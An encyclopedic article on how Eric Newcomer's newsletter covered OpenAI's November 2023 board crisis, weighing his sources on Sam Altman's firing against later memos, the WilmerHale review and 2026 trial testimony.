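# The Newcomer newsletter's reporting on OpenAI's November 2023 board crisis

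## The five days at OpenAI and the newsletter that covered them

Newcomer is an independent newsletter on startups and venture capital that the journalist Eric Newcomer started in 2020. In November 2023 it covered a five-day fight over who should run OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November. By late Tuesday, with investors pressing for his return and nearly all the staff threatening to quit, the company had agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving. Newcomer published a short post on the day of the firing (the first-day post) and, over the weekend, a column arguing that nobody should rush the board into reversing its decision (the weekend column).

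### A charity in control of a business

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at unfamiliar tasks, benefits all of humanity. In 2019, its leaders set up a capped-profit company, which limited investors' returns, to raise capital. The original nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled the company, and the nonprofit's board kept the power to dismiss the chief executive.

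OpenAI's directors had an odd job by Silicon Valley standards, because they answered to a mission rather than to shareholders and could in principle pursue it at the investors' expense. In *Archive for November 17, 2023*, a running collection of coverage, Tsai (2023) quotes Keach Hagey and colleagues at the Wall Street Journal, who wrote that the board's sole purpose was to make sure OpenAI developed AI for humanity's benefit, "even if that means wiping out its investors". OpenAI put it more mildly in its announcement of the firing, which Newcomer reprinted in full, saying that most of the directors were independent and that the independent ones held no equity.

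OpenAI's business depended heavily on Microsoft, which had committed at least $13 billion, according to Fortune (2023), but had so far delivered only some of it. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune called the structure "basically a time bomb" because OpenAI relied on a single corporation for most of its cash and computing power. A later article in Fortune (2023) put Microsoft's share of the for-profit subsidiary at 49%. Microsoft still had no seat on the nonprofit board. Under the bylaws, a majority of directors could remove any director without warning or a formal meeting, provided they consented in writing.

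Six people sat on that board on the morning of 17 November:

- Sam Altman, co-founder and chief executive, who had earlier run the startup accelerator Y Combinator
- Greg Brockman, co-founder, president and chairman of the board
- Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Helen Toner, director of strategy and foundational research grants at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology
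- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, whom Fortune (2023) identified as chief executive of GeoSim Systems

Of the six directors, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI, and D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley were independent. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, had left the board in March 2023, and Shivon Zilis, a venture capitalist, and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, also left that year. The remaining directors had fought over who should fill the empty seats, according to a New York Times report that Willison (2023) summarises in *22nd November 2023*. Because those seats were still empty, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley had four of the six votes, enough to fire Altman, whereas on a board of nine they would have needed a fifth.

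Toner and McCauley had both worked in effective altruism, as the technology newsletter Platformer pointed out in *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Effective altruism is a movement that seeks to do the most good with given resources, and part of it prioritizes catastrophic risks from AI. In one school of thought about AI, as the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) described it, the worry is that people will unwittingly create an all-powerful system, with potentially disastrous results for humanity. Other outlets mentioned the movement in their accounts of the crisis that month, but Eric Newcomer mentioned it in neither his first-day post nor his weekend column.

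### From the firing to the return

- Friday 17 November. Around midday in San Francisco, OpenAI announced that Altman was leaving both his job and the board. The directors had concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors took the chairmanship away from Brockman but expected him to stay on as an employee; he resigned the same day. Newcomer published the first-day post.
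- Saturday 18 November. Executives and investors set about getting Altman back. Alex Heath and Nilay Patel of The Verge, in a report that Tsai excerpts, cited a source close to Altman who said that the board had agreed in principle to resign and let him return, and had then wavered past a 5 p.m. deadline.
- Sunday 19 November. The talks stalled over who would sit on the board and what its role would be. Newcomer published the weekend column. That night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder and former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. Altman decided the same evening to join Microsoft, by his own account in a post that Newman (2023), in *He's Back*, reproduces.
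- Monday 20 November. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced overnight that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, though he conceded on CNBC that neither had officially signed on. More than 600 OpenAI employees put their names to a letter saying that they might follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reappointed him. The count eventually reached 745 of about 770. Sutskever signed as well, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.
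- Tuesday 21 November. Late in the day OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" for Altman to return, as Kerr (2023), in *OpenAI reinstates Sam Altman as its chief executive*, reported for NPR. The new initial board had three members: Bret Taylor, former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, the economist and former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat.
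- Wednesday 22 November. The country woke to the news of Altman's return, with the details still under negotiation. His formal reinstatement came a week later, on 29 November, when Microsoft also gained a non-voting observer on the board, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reinstates Altman as CEO with changes to the governing board* (2023).

Eric Newcomer most likely published his weekend column, *Give OpenAI's Board Some Time*, on Sunday 19 November. He referred to what he had written "on Friday" and quoted a joke posted "yesterday", when Altman's reinstatement seemed likely at any minute, which fits the reports of Saturday 18 November. He didn't mention Shear's appointment or Altman's going to Microsoft, either of which would have changed the argument. The column was out by about eight on Monday morning, San Francisco time, when the technologist Ben Werdmuller recommended it in a link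 post of the same title and noted that Newcomer had written it before the Microsoft news broke (Werdmuller, 2023). Newcomer was therefore arguing for patience while the talks were still going on, about two days before the board gave way.

### A one-reporter newsletter with a conference attached

Owens recounts in *How Eric Newcomer scaled his startups newsletter into a $2 million business* that Eric Newcomer moved to California in mid-2013 to write for the startup that became The Information, a technology news site. He then spent six years as a technology reporter at Bloomberg before starting his own newsletter on Substack, which lets writers sell subscriptions. The newsletter carries funding scoops, interviews, confidential documents from venture firms and opinion pieces about the startup industry.

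Newcomer was a small operation in November 2023. Axios' *Substack writer Eric Newcomer says his revenue surpassed $1M in 2023* (2024) reported in January 2024 that Eric Newcomer had hired his first reporter; until then, his only other employee, Riley Konsella, had run the business side. The newsletter had more than 75,000 free subscribers and more than 2,000 paid subscribers at $200 a year. Eric Newcomer told Axios that his readers were mostly technology professionals, venture capitalists and startup founders, and that he could not imagine ever moving beyond that audience. The newsletter's subscription page advertises it to "investors and leaders".

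Subscriptions probably brought in less than half of the newsletter's 2023 revenue. Eric Newcomer told Axios that revenue had passed $1 million that year, after Substack's 10% cut, but declined to break it down. Axios estimated subscriptions at roughly $300,000 to $400,000, so the rest would have come from events and sponsorship. The mix has stayed similar as the business has grown. Owens later found it on course for $2 million a year, with a twice-yearly conference as the largest source. Newcomer owned the company outright and had raised no money from venture firms or other outside investors, but venture investors could still matter to him as readers, sources and guests.

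The conference is the Cerebral Valley AI Summit, named after a nickname for the cluster of AI startups around San Francisco's Hayes Valley. Eric Newcomer runs it with two friends, Max Child and James Wilsterman, who founded Volley, which makes AI voice games. Newcomer says the summit grew out of his bachelor party. He was already flying to California to celebrate with them, and they suggested holding a small event at Volley's office to make it a business trip. About 200 people attended the first summit on 30 March 2023. At a dinner for the speakers, Ali Ghodsi, chief executive of the data company Databricks, met Naveen Rao, founder of the AI startup MosaicML. A few months later, Databricks bought MosaicML for $1.3 billion. Newcomer wrote in *Announcing Cerebral Valley 2*, the invitation to the second summit, that he did not get a fee.

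That second summit was held on Wednesday 15 November, two days before the firing. Attendance was by invitation, with some preference for paying subscribers, and tickets cost $1,599, or $299 for founders. More than 300 founders, investors and technology executives filled the SFJAZZ Center, according to *Cerebral Valley AI Summit 2* (Newcomer, 2023).

### What the summit gave its host

Altman came to the speaker dinner that evening. In the first-day post, Eric Newcomer recalled that Altman was "well-dressed and seemed in good spirits". He wrote that the two had not talked much and that he had given Altman a quick rundown of the day's panels. Newcomer was in the room with Altman two days before the dismissal, but he learned little there beyond Altman's apparent mood.

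D'Angelo's absence is the more interesting detail. Newcomer's *What We Learned at the Cerebral Valley AI Summit* records that he spoke at the first summit in March, on stage with the startup founder Harrison Chase and an investor from the venture firm Benchmark. In November he "dropped out of Cerebral Valley at the last minute", Eric Newcomer wrote on the day of the firing. As the host, Newcomer was in a position to know this first-hand. He gave no reason, so it would be a guess to say that D'Angelo stayed away because the board was preparing to act.

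Other guests knew OpenAI from the inside. The Cerebral Valley AI Summit programme lists Eric Newcomer as the interviewer of Hoffman, who had been an OpenAI director until that March, and Vinod Khosla, whose venture firm had invested in the company. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, interviewed Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, another former OpenAI director. A reporter who had spent Wednesday with them could expect them to answer a message on Friday. It is unknown whether any did, since Eric Newcomer named none of them as a source in either post.

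Eric Newcomer also had a commercial interest in these connections. He earned his living from people who invested in startups or ran them, and he needed them to keep coming to his events. Many of these people wanted Altman back, so any business influence on Newcomer's judgment would probably have favored Altman. Newcomer took the other side, and he predicted in the weekend column that this would not make him popular in many corners of Silicon Valley.

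But his guests did not all have the same interests. Mustafa Suleyman, whom he interviewed in the closing session, ran Inflection, an AI company that Hoffman had co-founded and that competed with OpenAI. D'Angelo, one of the four directors with whom the column urged patience, had spoken at his first summit and was due at his second. The first-day post mentioned the dinner and D'Angelo's withdrawal. Eric Newcomer did not mention the summit in the weekend column, where a sentence about it would have helped readers weigh his advice.

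HP and Oracle were the main sponsors in November 2023, and an Oracle advertisement ran inside the summit write-up dated 17 November. In the invitation, Eric Newcomer had offered companies sponsorship of "the event and our coverage of it", a phrase that would trouble an editor at a traditional newspaper. In early December, about two weeks after Altman's return, Newcomer's *Watch the Full Cerebral Valley AI Summit* carried an advertisement from Microsoft, the company with the most money at stake in OpenAI. It promoted Microsoft for Startups, a programme offering young companies free computing credits and access to OpenAI's models. There is no evidence that the advertisement affected the coverage of the firing. The investment firms Kleiner Perkins, Alkeon Capital and Pear VC first sponsored the summit in 2024, according to Newcomer's *What's New at Cerebral Valley This Year*.

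## What Newcomer reported, and from what sources

Most of the facts in the first-day post came directly from OpenAI. Across both posts, Eric Newcomer attributed only two claims to his own unnamed sources: that Altman had been asked to leave the accelerator Y Combinator, and that some OpenAI directors thought he was dishonest. He based the rest on what he had seen himself, an article he wrote in 2021, public statements, other outlets' reports and his own judgment.

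### The post from the plane

Eric Newcomer wrote the first-day post on a flight home to New York while messaging sources, and he asked readers to get in touch if they knew anything. With little else to go on, he led with the board's announcement. The announcement is solid evidence of what the directors had decided and of the reason they were willing to give in public, but it doesn't show whether that reason was true or complete. The directors wrote of a "deliberative review process" but did not say what they had reviewed or how long it took.

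Newcomer admitted that he did not know the backstory. His only hint at a motive was his remark that everyone wanted to know how much money OpenAI had "really been burning". That probably reflects what people in his circle were asking that afternoon, but he gave no figure or source, did not connect the spending to the firing, and did not mention it again in the weekend column.

Newcomer himself saw Altman in good spirits at the Wednesday dinner, and there is no reason to doubt his account. But Altman's mood doesn't show whether he suspected that the board was about to fire him, because he could have been hiding his suspicion.

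### Altman's changing titles at Y Combinator

"This isn't Altman's first awkward departure," Eric Newcomer went on, and he reprinted a long passage from Newcomer's *Odds and Ends*, a June 2021 article. It traced how Altman had gone from president of Y Combinator to having no connection with the firm:

- **President to chairman.** On 8 March 2019 the firm announced in a blog post that Altman was "transitioning to Chairman". People Matters' *Silicon Valley Accelerator Y Combinator's President Sam Altman to step down* quotes more of the passage, in which the firm explained that he had handed his operational duties to other partners so that he could spend more time on OpenAI. Somerville (2019), in *Sam Altman steps down as president of startup program Y Combinator*, reported for Reuters the same day that he would remain as chairman.
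- **Chairman to adviser.** On 20 May Altman (2019) announced that Geoff Ralston was taking over as president and that he himself would "of course, remain an advisor". He did not mention the chairmanship.
- **Adviser to no affiliation.** On 27 January 2020 a Wikipedia user called Opazazzyzen changed Altman's entry to say that he was "no longer affiliated with YC", and cited nothing for it.

Eric Newcomer searched for the username, and the first result was the Instagram account of Lindsay Amos, Y Combinator's director of communications. A matching username is weak evidence, so he emailed her. Amos replied that Altman had intended to become an adviser but that the plans "never moved forward", and that she had updated Wikipedia and the company database Crunchbase to clear up confusion. This is the best-sourced reporting in either post because it relies on dated public documents and a named official's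 on-the-record statement.

Eric Newcomer mistakenly wrote that Ralston's appointment came in the "same month" as the March announcement. It came more than two months later, and Amos's email, which Newcomer quoted a few lines further down, gives the right month. The error, which he reprinted in 2023, makes the retreat from the chairmanship look more abrupt than it was.

A later copy of Y Combinator's March announcement, Y Combinator (2019), no longer has the passage about Altman, which makes the story harder to check. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz found in an April 2026 investigation for The New Yorker that the firm first changed the sentence to say that Altman had "stepped away from any formal position" and then deleted it. Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) quotes their investigation at length. They date the original sentence to a May 2019 post, but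 the Reuters report shows that it was out by 8 March. They also found a 2021 regulatory filing that still listed Altman as chairman. Altman told them that he didn't learn of the filing until much later.

In 2021, when several prominent people around Y Combinator were complaining about the press, Eric Newcomer argued that the firm itself was less than open. He cited its handling of the news of Altman's exit, which he called "strange, some might say duplicitous". He used footnotes to report what he knew about the underlying quarrel. Altman had pushed to open in China against some resistance, his growing focus on OpenAI annoyed some of the partners, and his fame irritated people at a firm that ran as a partnership. One source said the staged exit was partly meant to appease the investors in the firm's funds. Eric Newcomer conceded that he did not have the full story, and that the founders' longstanding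 support for Altman made it hard to speak of a falling-out.

The first-day post reprinted the main text without those footnotes, so readers in 2023 did not see the caveat and read a story about a firm's evasive publicity as one about Altman.

### Did Y Combinator ask him to leave?

Directly below the excerpt from the 2021 story, Eric Newcomer added one sentence saying a source had told him that Altman "was asked to leave YC because he was too absentee". This claim dates from 17 November 2023 and does not appear in the 2021 story. A reader could easily think it does, and Newcomer wrote in his weekend column that he had "resurfaced" the departure on Friday.

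The timing affects how much the claim can be trusted. Someone who had kept quiet for years may have felt free to talk once Altman had been fired, or may have wanted to hurt him further. Eric Newcomer did not describe the source's position or say how the source knew or who had done the asking.

The Washington Post soon published a harsher version. Al-Sibai's *This Apparently Wasn't the First Time Sam Altman Was Dramatically Fired* reports that three people told the Post that Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder and something of a mentor to Altman, had flown from Britain to San Francisco to fire him in person. Al-Sibai credited the Post with revealing the dismissal, though Newcomer had already published the milder claim. Three sources are stronger support than Newcomer's one, but they were also anonymous, and Newcomer's source may have been among them.

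Graham has denied it repeatedly. In a 2024 statement that Daring Fireball reproduces, he wrote that Altman had run both Y Combinator and OpenAI for several years. When OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as its chief executive, Jessica Livingston, Graham's wife and co-founder of Y Combinator, told Altman that if he was going to work full-time on OpenAI, they should find someone else to run Y Combinator. Altman agreed. Graham added that they would have been just as happy if Altman had found someone else to run OpenAI: "We didn't want him to leave, just to choose one or the other."

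Although described as a denial, Graham's account partly agrees with Newcomer's. In both, Altman gave Y Combinator too little time because of OpenAI, and someone at the firm raised this with him. The accounts differ on whether he had a real choice.

Farrow and Marantz reported that by 2018 several partners had complained to Graham about Altman's behavior, and that Graham later told colleagues that "Sam had been lying to us all the time". Graham answered on X that this came from a conversation about whether the partners were happy. He said Altman had told the founders that they all were, but a partner then said otherwise, and Graham concluded that Altman was either out of touch or lying. Graham added that Altman's successor had made the same mistake about the partners' mood.

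Graham may have a financial reason to be careful. Gruber (2026), who writes Daring Fireball, reported that Y Combinator owns about 0.6% of OpenAI, a stake worth more than $5 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. The 0.6% figure comes from one unnamed person who knows several OpenAI investors. Gruber thought journalists who quote Graham on Altman's character should disclose the stake, but he didn't think it invalidated Graham's opinion.

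Newcomer's sentence holds up reasonably well if "asked to leave" can cover an ultimatum. The reason it gave, absence, has the most support, since even Graham's version depends on it. Whether "fired" is accurate remains in dispute.

Newcomer returned to the episode on 7 May 2025 in *Sam Altman Tries Bending the World to OpenAI's Will* (Dotan, 2025), by Tom Dotan, who had just joined the newsletter from the Wall Street Journal. Dotan wrote that Altman had "declared himself" chairman in "a pre-emptive blog post", and that the partners had "reportedly" never agreed. The word "reportedly" suggests that he was relaying other people's work. The March 2019 post carries Y Combinator's byline, so Dotan's account is right only if Altman published it in the firm's name, which he could have done as its sitting president. Eric Newcomer gave a different account in 2021, when he thought that the firm had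 lowered Altman's title in stages to avoid any suggestion of ill will.

### What his sources said about the directors

The most important original reporting is in the weekend column. Eric Newcomer wrote that some directors "genuinely felt Altman was dishonest and unreliable" in his communications with them, and that some believed they could not oversee the company because they could not believe what he told them. He attributed this to "sources". Altman declined to comment.

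The board had already complained publicly that a lack of candor had hindered its work. Eric Newcomer's column added that at least some directors meant it. His sources told him to take "not consistently candid" at face value, while many people assumed that weekend that the phrase was lawyers' language covering for something else. Fortune (2024) later quoted Toner, by name, as saying much the same as Newcomer's sources about the loss of trust.

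Newcomer did not say how many directors believed Altman had misled them, or which ones, and he gave no example of a false statement. His sources could have been directors or people who had heard from them. Either way, their word is evidence of what the directors believed but does not establish whether Altman had in fact misled them.

Elsewhere in the column, Newcomer relied on other outlets and mostly said so. Bloomberg had reported Altman's attempt to raise billions for a chip venture. Newcomer marked two other accounts as hearsay, one about talks with the investor Masayoshi Son and the designer Jony Ive over a hardware company, and the other about efforts by Microsoft and two investment firms to bring Altman back.

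Eric Newcomer also passed on a "whispered narrative" about Altman. Sceptics used to say that Altman had led a failed startup, won Graham's affection and then owed his stature to Y Combinator, but OpenAI's success had quieted them. Such gossip can show that Altman's private reputation was more mixed than his public one, and Newcomer used it that way when public opinion in the industry was almost entirely on Altman's side. The investor Ron Conway had compared the firing to Apple's removal of Steve Jobs in 1985, a comparison that also made the headline of Lichtenberg and Ivanova (2023), *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman's firing the biggest tech scandal*. But nobody can verify the gossip Newcomer reported, and it concerned Altman's talent more than his honesty.

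### What he inferred about the board

Eric Newcomer presented two of his conclusions about the board as his own opinion. He did not think that the directors had "any one single skeleton" in mind, and he sensed that the decision had been "stewing for a while". Both fit what his sources had told him, because people usually come to feel that they can't believe someone over several incidents. He could not establish either conclusion that weekend, since an outsider can hardly prove that no hidden scandal exists, and the only public sign of a long deliberation was the board's phrase about a review.

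His third point was better supported. He wrote that the departures of Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had given the remaining members more voting power. The vote count supports this and explains how the four were able to act. But nobody knows how the three would have voted, so the four might still have succeeded on the larger board.

Zilis in particular was not an obvious ally of Altman's. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) describes her as the mother of four of Elon Musk's children. Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, had fallen out with Altman. After Musk left, Zilis kept him informed of the board's decisions while she was a member.

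### The Anthropic and Musk precedents

Eric Newcomer wrote, "These board members are not the first people to question Altman's integrity," and cited three earlier breakups in support, including the one with Y Combinator. The problems he listed there were distraction, aggressive personal investing alongside the accelerator, hasty expansion and a firm whose brand had merged with its president, which are complaints about ambition and attention. He drew a fair parallel with Altman's side projects and fame at OpenAI, but his reporting by then did not show anyone at Y Combinator accusing Altman of lying.

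Eric Newcomer also pointed to Anthropic, the AI company that Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and other former OpenAI employees founded. He wrote that OpenAI's approach had troubled them enough to start a company more focused on safety. He asked what, or who, had worried them so much, and answered that Altman was "certainly at the center of that decision", but cited no source. Altman ran OpenAI, so he would have been at the center of any argument about its direction, including an honest disagreement over how much caution the technology called for.

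Later reporting makes the personal explanation more likely. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026), Amodei was among the OpenAI staff who compiled memos recording what Farrow and Marantz called "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". His notes from his time at OpenAI are stronger evidence than anything he might say now as the head of a competitor. But they are only one person's account, and his colleagues may have left for other reasons, so distrust of Altman and disagreement about safety could both have contributed to the departures.

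Eric Newcomer mentioned Musk in only one sentence of the column, reminding readers that Musk and Altman "had a breakup over OpenAI". He did not give a cause, so the episode showed only that two powerful founders had quarrelled.

The two sides gave their explanations in spring 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial in Oakland. According to Schrager in the Daily Journal, Altman testified that Musk had tried to control the company in its early days, while the founders were weighing for-profit models. Altman also said that Musk left in 2018 because he had lost faith in the company. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the court saw an email in which Musk wrote that OpenAI would never be a "serious counterweight" to Google's DeepMind. Musk's lawyers tried to show that Altman and Brockman were intent on personal profit despite the nonprofit mission, OPB reported. According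 to PBS, OpenAI's lawyers countered that nobody had promised to keep the company a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was trying to help his own AI company, xAI.

Each man had much to gain from his version of events. A fight over control of OpenAI could explain the break even if Altman deceived no one, so this is the weakest of the three precedents.

Eric Newcomer's sentence about integrity was right, however, as a claim about what people had said of Altman. Musk's lawyer asked Altman on the stand whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he answered, "I have heard people say that."

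### How other writers received the column

The few published reactions were warm, and all used the word "nuanced". The blog Pixel Envy called Newcomer's column the "most nuanced and careful interpretation" of the weekend's events its author had read so far. In his link post, Werdmuller called it a "nuanced, intelligent take". He agreed that the board had handled its publicity badly, but thought people had been too quick to call its actions stupid while the reasons were still unknown. A reader commenting under the column called it a "good nuanced take" after a weekend of talk about coups and Steve Jobs.

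Both bloggers quoted the passage in which Eric Newcomer reported from his sources that directors could not believe what Altman told them. Neither had reporting of his own to add.

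## The board's motives in later documents and testimony

Eric Newcomer's sources were right about what the directors believed. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley have since said under oath that they doubted Altman's honesty, and Toner has said that all four directors who fired him had stopped believing him. It is harder to settle whether Altman lied to them. He denies it, and much of the detailed evidence came from one executive, Murati, who wanted him to keep his job.

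### Sutskever's 52-page memo

The fullest known case against Altman from before the firing is a 52-page memo that Sutskever sent to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. Lawyers in Musk's suit questioned him about it on 1 October 2025, and *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces part of the session. Sutskever wrote on the memo's first page that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. He testified that he believed this at the time and thought the board should fire Altman. He kept the memo from Altman because he felt that Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear if he knew about them. He also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

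Sutskever compiled the Altman memo at the independent directors' request. After he told them his concerns, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Most or all of the ones he used came from Murati. One section accused Altman of lying to her about a safety check on GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest language model. The dispute was over what Jason Kwon, a senior company lawyer, thought about sending the model to the deployment safety board, an internal panel that reviewed models before release. Sutskever never asked Kwon, and he didn't speak to several other people in the memo. "It didn't occur to me," he said. By 2025 he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", though he had found no new facts that changed his view.

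Some of the complaints came from his own experience. He said Altman had told him and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. He also faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Dario Amodei's demand to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, which Amodei made before leaving to co-found Anthropic. The second complaint is about evasiveness more than lying. It also complicates the Anthropic precedent in Newcomer's weekend column, because it suggests that a struggle over who ran the research played some part in Amodei's break with OpenAI.

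Sutskever also wrote in the memo that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. He based this on Murati, who told him she had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. The story was therefore circulating inside OpenAI before Newcomer published its own version, but Sutskever's thirdhand account doesn't add to the evidence that it was true.

### What insiders told the press

None of this was public in November 2023, and anonymous accounts circulated in its place. Around the time of Altman's return, reporters wrote about a letter in which OpenAI researchers had supposedly warned the directors about Q*, an unreleased research project. According to Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet*, the board never received such a letter. Nor did it receive a second letter, which Musk shared on X and which accused Altman and Brockman of "deceit and manipulation". The second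 letter fits Newcomer's account well, but it can't count as support because it gave few specifics and didn't show that it came from OpenAI staff, as it claimed.

Toner gave her first long interview on the subject in May 2024, on the podcast The TED AI Show. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reported her claim that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. Her best-known example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which the directors learned about on Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She said the board took so long to act because he could always give an innocent-sounding explanation.

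Toner said in the interview that, in the end, all four directors "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". Her account is so close to what Newcomer's sources had said in the weekend column that she, or someone who had talked to her, could have been among them. If so, the interview shows who the original claim came from but doesn't independently confirm it.

Zilis, another former director who was on the board at the time, backed up the ChatGPT example. She testified in 2026 that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about releasing the chatbot "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Her ties to Musk are a reason for some caution, but she and Toner both remembered the board being left out, despite being on different sides of the company's politics.

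### The WilmerHale review

On 8 December 2023 a special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the firing. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and went through more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024:

- A breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors led to the firing.
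- The board's public statement of 17 November accurately described its decision and its reasons.
- The directors acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".
- They moved quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without giving Altman a chance to respond.
- They expected the firing to ease management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company.

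WilmerHale also ruled out several other explanations: product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, and its statements to investors, customers or business partners. In its first-day post, Newcomer had asked how much money OpenAI had been burning, but according to WilmerHale's findings, that was not why the board acted.

The finding about the board's statement is more relevant to the weekend column, which had taken "not consistently candid" at face value. WilmerHale, which had far better access, also concluded that the directors had given their real reasons.

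OpenAI published only a summary of the report. The summary gives no example of a statement that the directors doubted, and it does not address whether Altman lied. As Fortune (2024) pointed out, it effectively cleared the board for firing Altman but also found that the board did not have to fire him. The committee's members had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI announced his return to the board when it released the findings. These circumstances give some reason to discount the conclusions that favored him, but much less reason to doubt the finding that his accusers meant what they said.

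### What the witnesses said in Oakland

Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers used the firing to attack Altman's credibility at the 2026 trial. Musk owned a competing AI company, which is a reason not to treat the selection of evidence as neutral. Still, the trial was the first time a jury had heard the people involved explain themselves under oath.

Toner said in video testimony that the directors had seen a pattern in Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". She said a starting point was when Sutskever came to her with his own concerns, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026).

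McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight, and complaints from senior staff. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said in testimony that The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. She had also heard that other people at the company were copying the behavior. Atkins (2026) drew the headline *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* from that part of her testimony.

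In the most specific example, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the deployment safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) recounts that when a lawyer asked whether this was true, she answered "no". Her account is better evidence than the memo's version because she was describing what Altman had said to her. She also complained that he would tell one person one thing and the next the opposite. But she described her criticism as "completely management related", and she had pressed the board in 2023 for a fuller justification because she feared OpenAI would fall apart without him.

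Sutskever, who testified in person on 11 May, confirmed that he had written the memo. He said he later backtracked and signed the letter calling for Altman's return, according to Fortune (2026).

Altman testified the next day. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, named the four witnesses and asked whether he agreed with what they had said about him. Altman replied that he wasn't aware of their testimony but did not agree. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he would not concede that the board had fired him for lying, and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. He also denied having fostered a "toxic culture of lying", SiliconANGLE reported. WilmerHale also found a breakdown in trust, a phrase that suits both sides because it leaves open who was at fault.

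All of these people had something at stake. Toner and McCauley had lost their seats and had a much-criticized decision to defend. Murati and Sutskever had each founded an AI company, but Sutskever still held a stake in OpenAI that had risen in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. That gave him a financial reason to go easy on Altman, so it counts for more that he stood by the memo. Murati's testimony also gains some weight because she had worked to get Altman reinstated. Altman was defending his job, because Musk was asking the court to remove him.

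KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with Altman and OpenAI. The suit was about the charity's mission, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman had misled his directors.

### Three things "safety" could mean

Many accounts attribute the firing to safety concerns. As late as June 2025, Fortune (2025) wrote that the original explanation was concern about Altman's leadership and communication, "particularly regarding AI safety". Safety concerns could mean alarm at a particular system, worry that OpenAI was releasing products too fast, or the belief that directors cannot keep an AI company safe if they can't believe its chief executive.

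There is almost no evidence that the board removed Altman out of alarm at a particular AI system. WilmerHale ruled out product safety as a reason, and Toner denied that a technical advance had frightened the board. Emmett Shear, who replaced Murati as interim chief executive, wrote at the time, in a post that Platformer quoted, that the directors had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety".

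There is also little evidence that the directors wanted slower releases. WilmerHale ruled out the pace of development as a motive, but this is not quite the same as the pace of release, so a small possibility remains that the latter played a part. Toner and Zilis both complained that Altman had not told the board about the launch of ChatGPT, but neither said that the chatbot should have come out later.

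The worry about oversight has much better support. McCauley testified that OpenAI's nonprofit structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, and that the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". According to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*, Sutskever had called Altman's conduct "not conducive to safe AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the deployment safety board had evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes this as one of the red flags that led to the firing. According to TechCrunch, Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on safety, testified that the model was not a huge risk but said the company needed to set strong precedents as the technology became more powerful.

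David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, gave a similar opinion about GPT-4 Turbo. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely said that it needed none. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was Musk's paid expert and was relying on facts that Molo had yet to prove, so his answer isn't evidence that Altman did this. But it does explain how WilmerHale's finding can be consistent with a concern for safety, since a director can think every current product is safe and still conclude that the board would have no way of knowing if the next one weren't.

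### Effective altruism and the idea of an ideological coup

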